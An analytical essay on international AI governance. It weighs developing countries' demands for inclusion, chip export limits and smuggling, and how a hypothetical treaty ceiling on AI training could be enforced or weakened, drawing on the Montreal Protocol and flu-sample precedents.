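In late September the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, describes this as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails on their rivalry. Official responses from developing countries are hard to find. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", but he said this at the launch of WAICO in July, before the dialogue was announced. Governments outside the talks might both resent them and be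 relieved that they are happening.

### Votes, chips and staff

A developing country's government may lack a say in the rules for AI, a share of the benefits, or people who can follow the negotiations. Developing countries often express these complaints as a single demand for inclusion, but solving one of the problems doesn't necessarily solve the others.

The simplest complaint is about who makes the decisions. *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in Geneva for a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said AI governance would fail if "shaped only by those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities". The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a "handful of large economies" could not decide alone. The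 council in the MIRI draft would have only two members.

The South Centre warned that poorer countries could come to depend on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own data. These countries already rely on very few suppliers. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, cites a RAND analysis that found American language models received about 93% of visits to the main platforms worldwide in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from Brazil's Igarapé Institute, warned that AI could concentrate power in a few countries and companies.

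Limits on chip exports strengthen this complaint. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let 18 close allies buy American AI chips freely and capped sales to well over a hundred other countries, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. None of the capped countries had agreed to the rule, and most had done nothing to provoke it. At WAICO's first meeting, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for every country and said technological restrictions widen the gaps between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran has its own reasons for saying this, since it is under American sanctions, but the G77 also wants technology transfer.

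Staff shortages get less attention. In April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support so that officials from developing countries could attend the Dialogue. Wang and Chen report in *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026) that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said poorer countries generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their safety and set standards. He added that China was helping to fill the gap. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses. The courses would produce more officials who understand AI, but their teachers would come from one of the two powers those officials may need to bargain with.

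Safety rules could also preserve the existing ranking of countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, an objection that also fits the position of many countries with far less power than China. The same ceiling on training for every country would leave today's leaders with the best models, most of the chips and nearly all the experienced researchers. Song recommends open-source models so that poorer countries can adapt AI to their own needs, but under a strict ceiling nobody could release better ones.

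Governments might object less if they shared MIRI's fear of superintelligence, but most seem to have other priorities. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is probably the closest thing to a survey of officials, but it is weak evidence because governments chose whether to respond and wrote for an audience that could offer them help.

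The Advisory Body surveyed experts and found that those from Western countries perceived the risks of AI differently from the others. It also listed topics that matter to poorer regions but are rarely on the agenda of the major initiatives, including access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. Citizens may worry about safety more than their governments do. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in India, Brazil and South Africa put safety ahead of innovation.

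### How an excluded country could weaken a ban

The Advisory Body argues that any red line on AI will be enforceable only with "global buy-in" and monitoring. It offers no evidence for this, and it concedes that the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, are becoming more expensive. Most developing countries couldn't train one today.

They could still help someone else do it, for example by letting chips through. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Many went through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would take about a month to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations. If the smuggled chips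 were that fast, 140,000 would make 140 such clusters.

The smugglers wanted money, and there is no sign that resentment of AI governance motivated them. A friendly government with too few customs officers could therefore be more dangerous to a ban than an angry one with a good customs service. A government that wants a different order can also cooperate out of self-interest. Malaysia, which has a fast-growing data-centre industry, began to require permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, while Washington was considering limits on Malaysia's purchases of them. A year later, Malaysia was among the first to sign the WAICO agreement.

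In 2007 a grievance over vaccines disrupted international monitoring of bird flu. Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Indonesia already had a vote in the organization, and its objection was to its share of the benefits. Four years later the members agreed on a framework under which countries share flu viruses, while manufacturers contribute money and commit to making some vaccines available to poorer countries in a pandemic. Indonesia had leverage because nobody else could supply its samples. A country that hosts large data centres could have similar leverage over AI inspectors.

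Even a small risk in each country matters when there are many countries. Suppose forty countries could host a hidden cluster, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting one run until it is too late. The ban then has about a 14% chance of lasting 50 years. If each country's risk were 0.01%, the chance would be 82%. Training inspectors and sharing benefits might reduce the risk that much, but so might chips that report their own location. The chips would work even in a resentful country, unless someone there learned to disable them.

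Excluded governments could also organise against a ban through WAICO. But China would help run the ban under the MIRI draft, and might bring many WAICO members into it. China would then have to explain to those members why the organisation it had founded to spread AI now supported a ceiling on AI. If China later left the ban, it would already have a group of partners in WAICO.

### Small groups and large ones

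Waiting for every country to agree can delay urgent action. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Baerbock, who defended the UN's role, told governments in Geneva not to wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI. She suggested that countries from different regions could start together, as they had on climate change. Governments might have even less time to act on superintelligence.

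Adding more members would not remove the main obstacle to a treaty either. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China can't accept outside access to its models and training. The dialogue announced in September is some progress, but discussing incidents is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors. If the two countries did agree on strict limits, they might reasonably fear that a hundred other governments would weaken them.

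In 1998, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally that treaties can achieve deeper cooperation if the keenest states begin alone and admit others gradually, because reluctant states then have less chance to weaken the rules at the start. But states that join later must accept rules they didn't write, which is what the G77 objects to.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with this problem unusually well. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. China and India still stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the transition through a fund. Developing countries had an equal share in managing it. By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol.

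An AI ban could copy only part of this. Industry found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, but a government that wanted superintelligence would have no substitute for it. The ban also couldn't give poorer countries ten extra years to train forbidden models, but it could offer them permitted computing power, medical and agricultural AI, and money for inspectors. The Advisory Body estimated that a global fund for AI skills and infrastructure would need $350 million to $1 billion a year. Even the larger sum is about $8.5 million a year for each of the 118 countries. The UN had not set up its proposed AI fund by the time of the Geneva meeting.

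The founders could also let a few governments keep control of urgent inspections while all members vote on how to distribute the shared benefits and whether to renew the ban. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, weaker members might tolerate unequal duties if they got something they wanted in return.

The Advisory Body accepts that small groups are understandable at an early stage but thinks wide representation becomes more important as governance matures. One reason to expect this is that, as algorithms improve, a forbidden training run will need fewer chips, until it fits in one ordinary data centre that many of the 118 countries could host.
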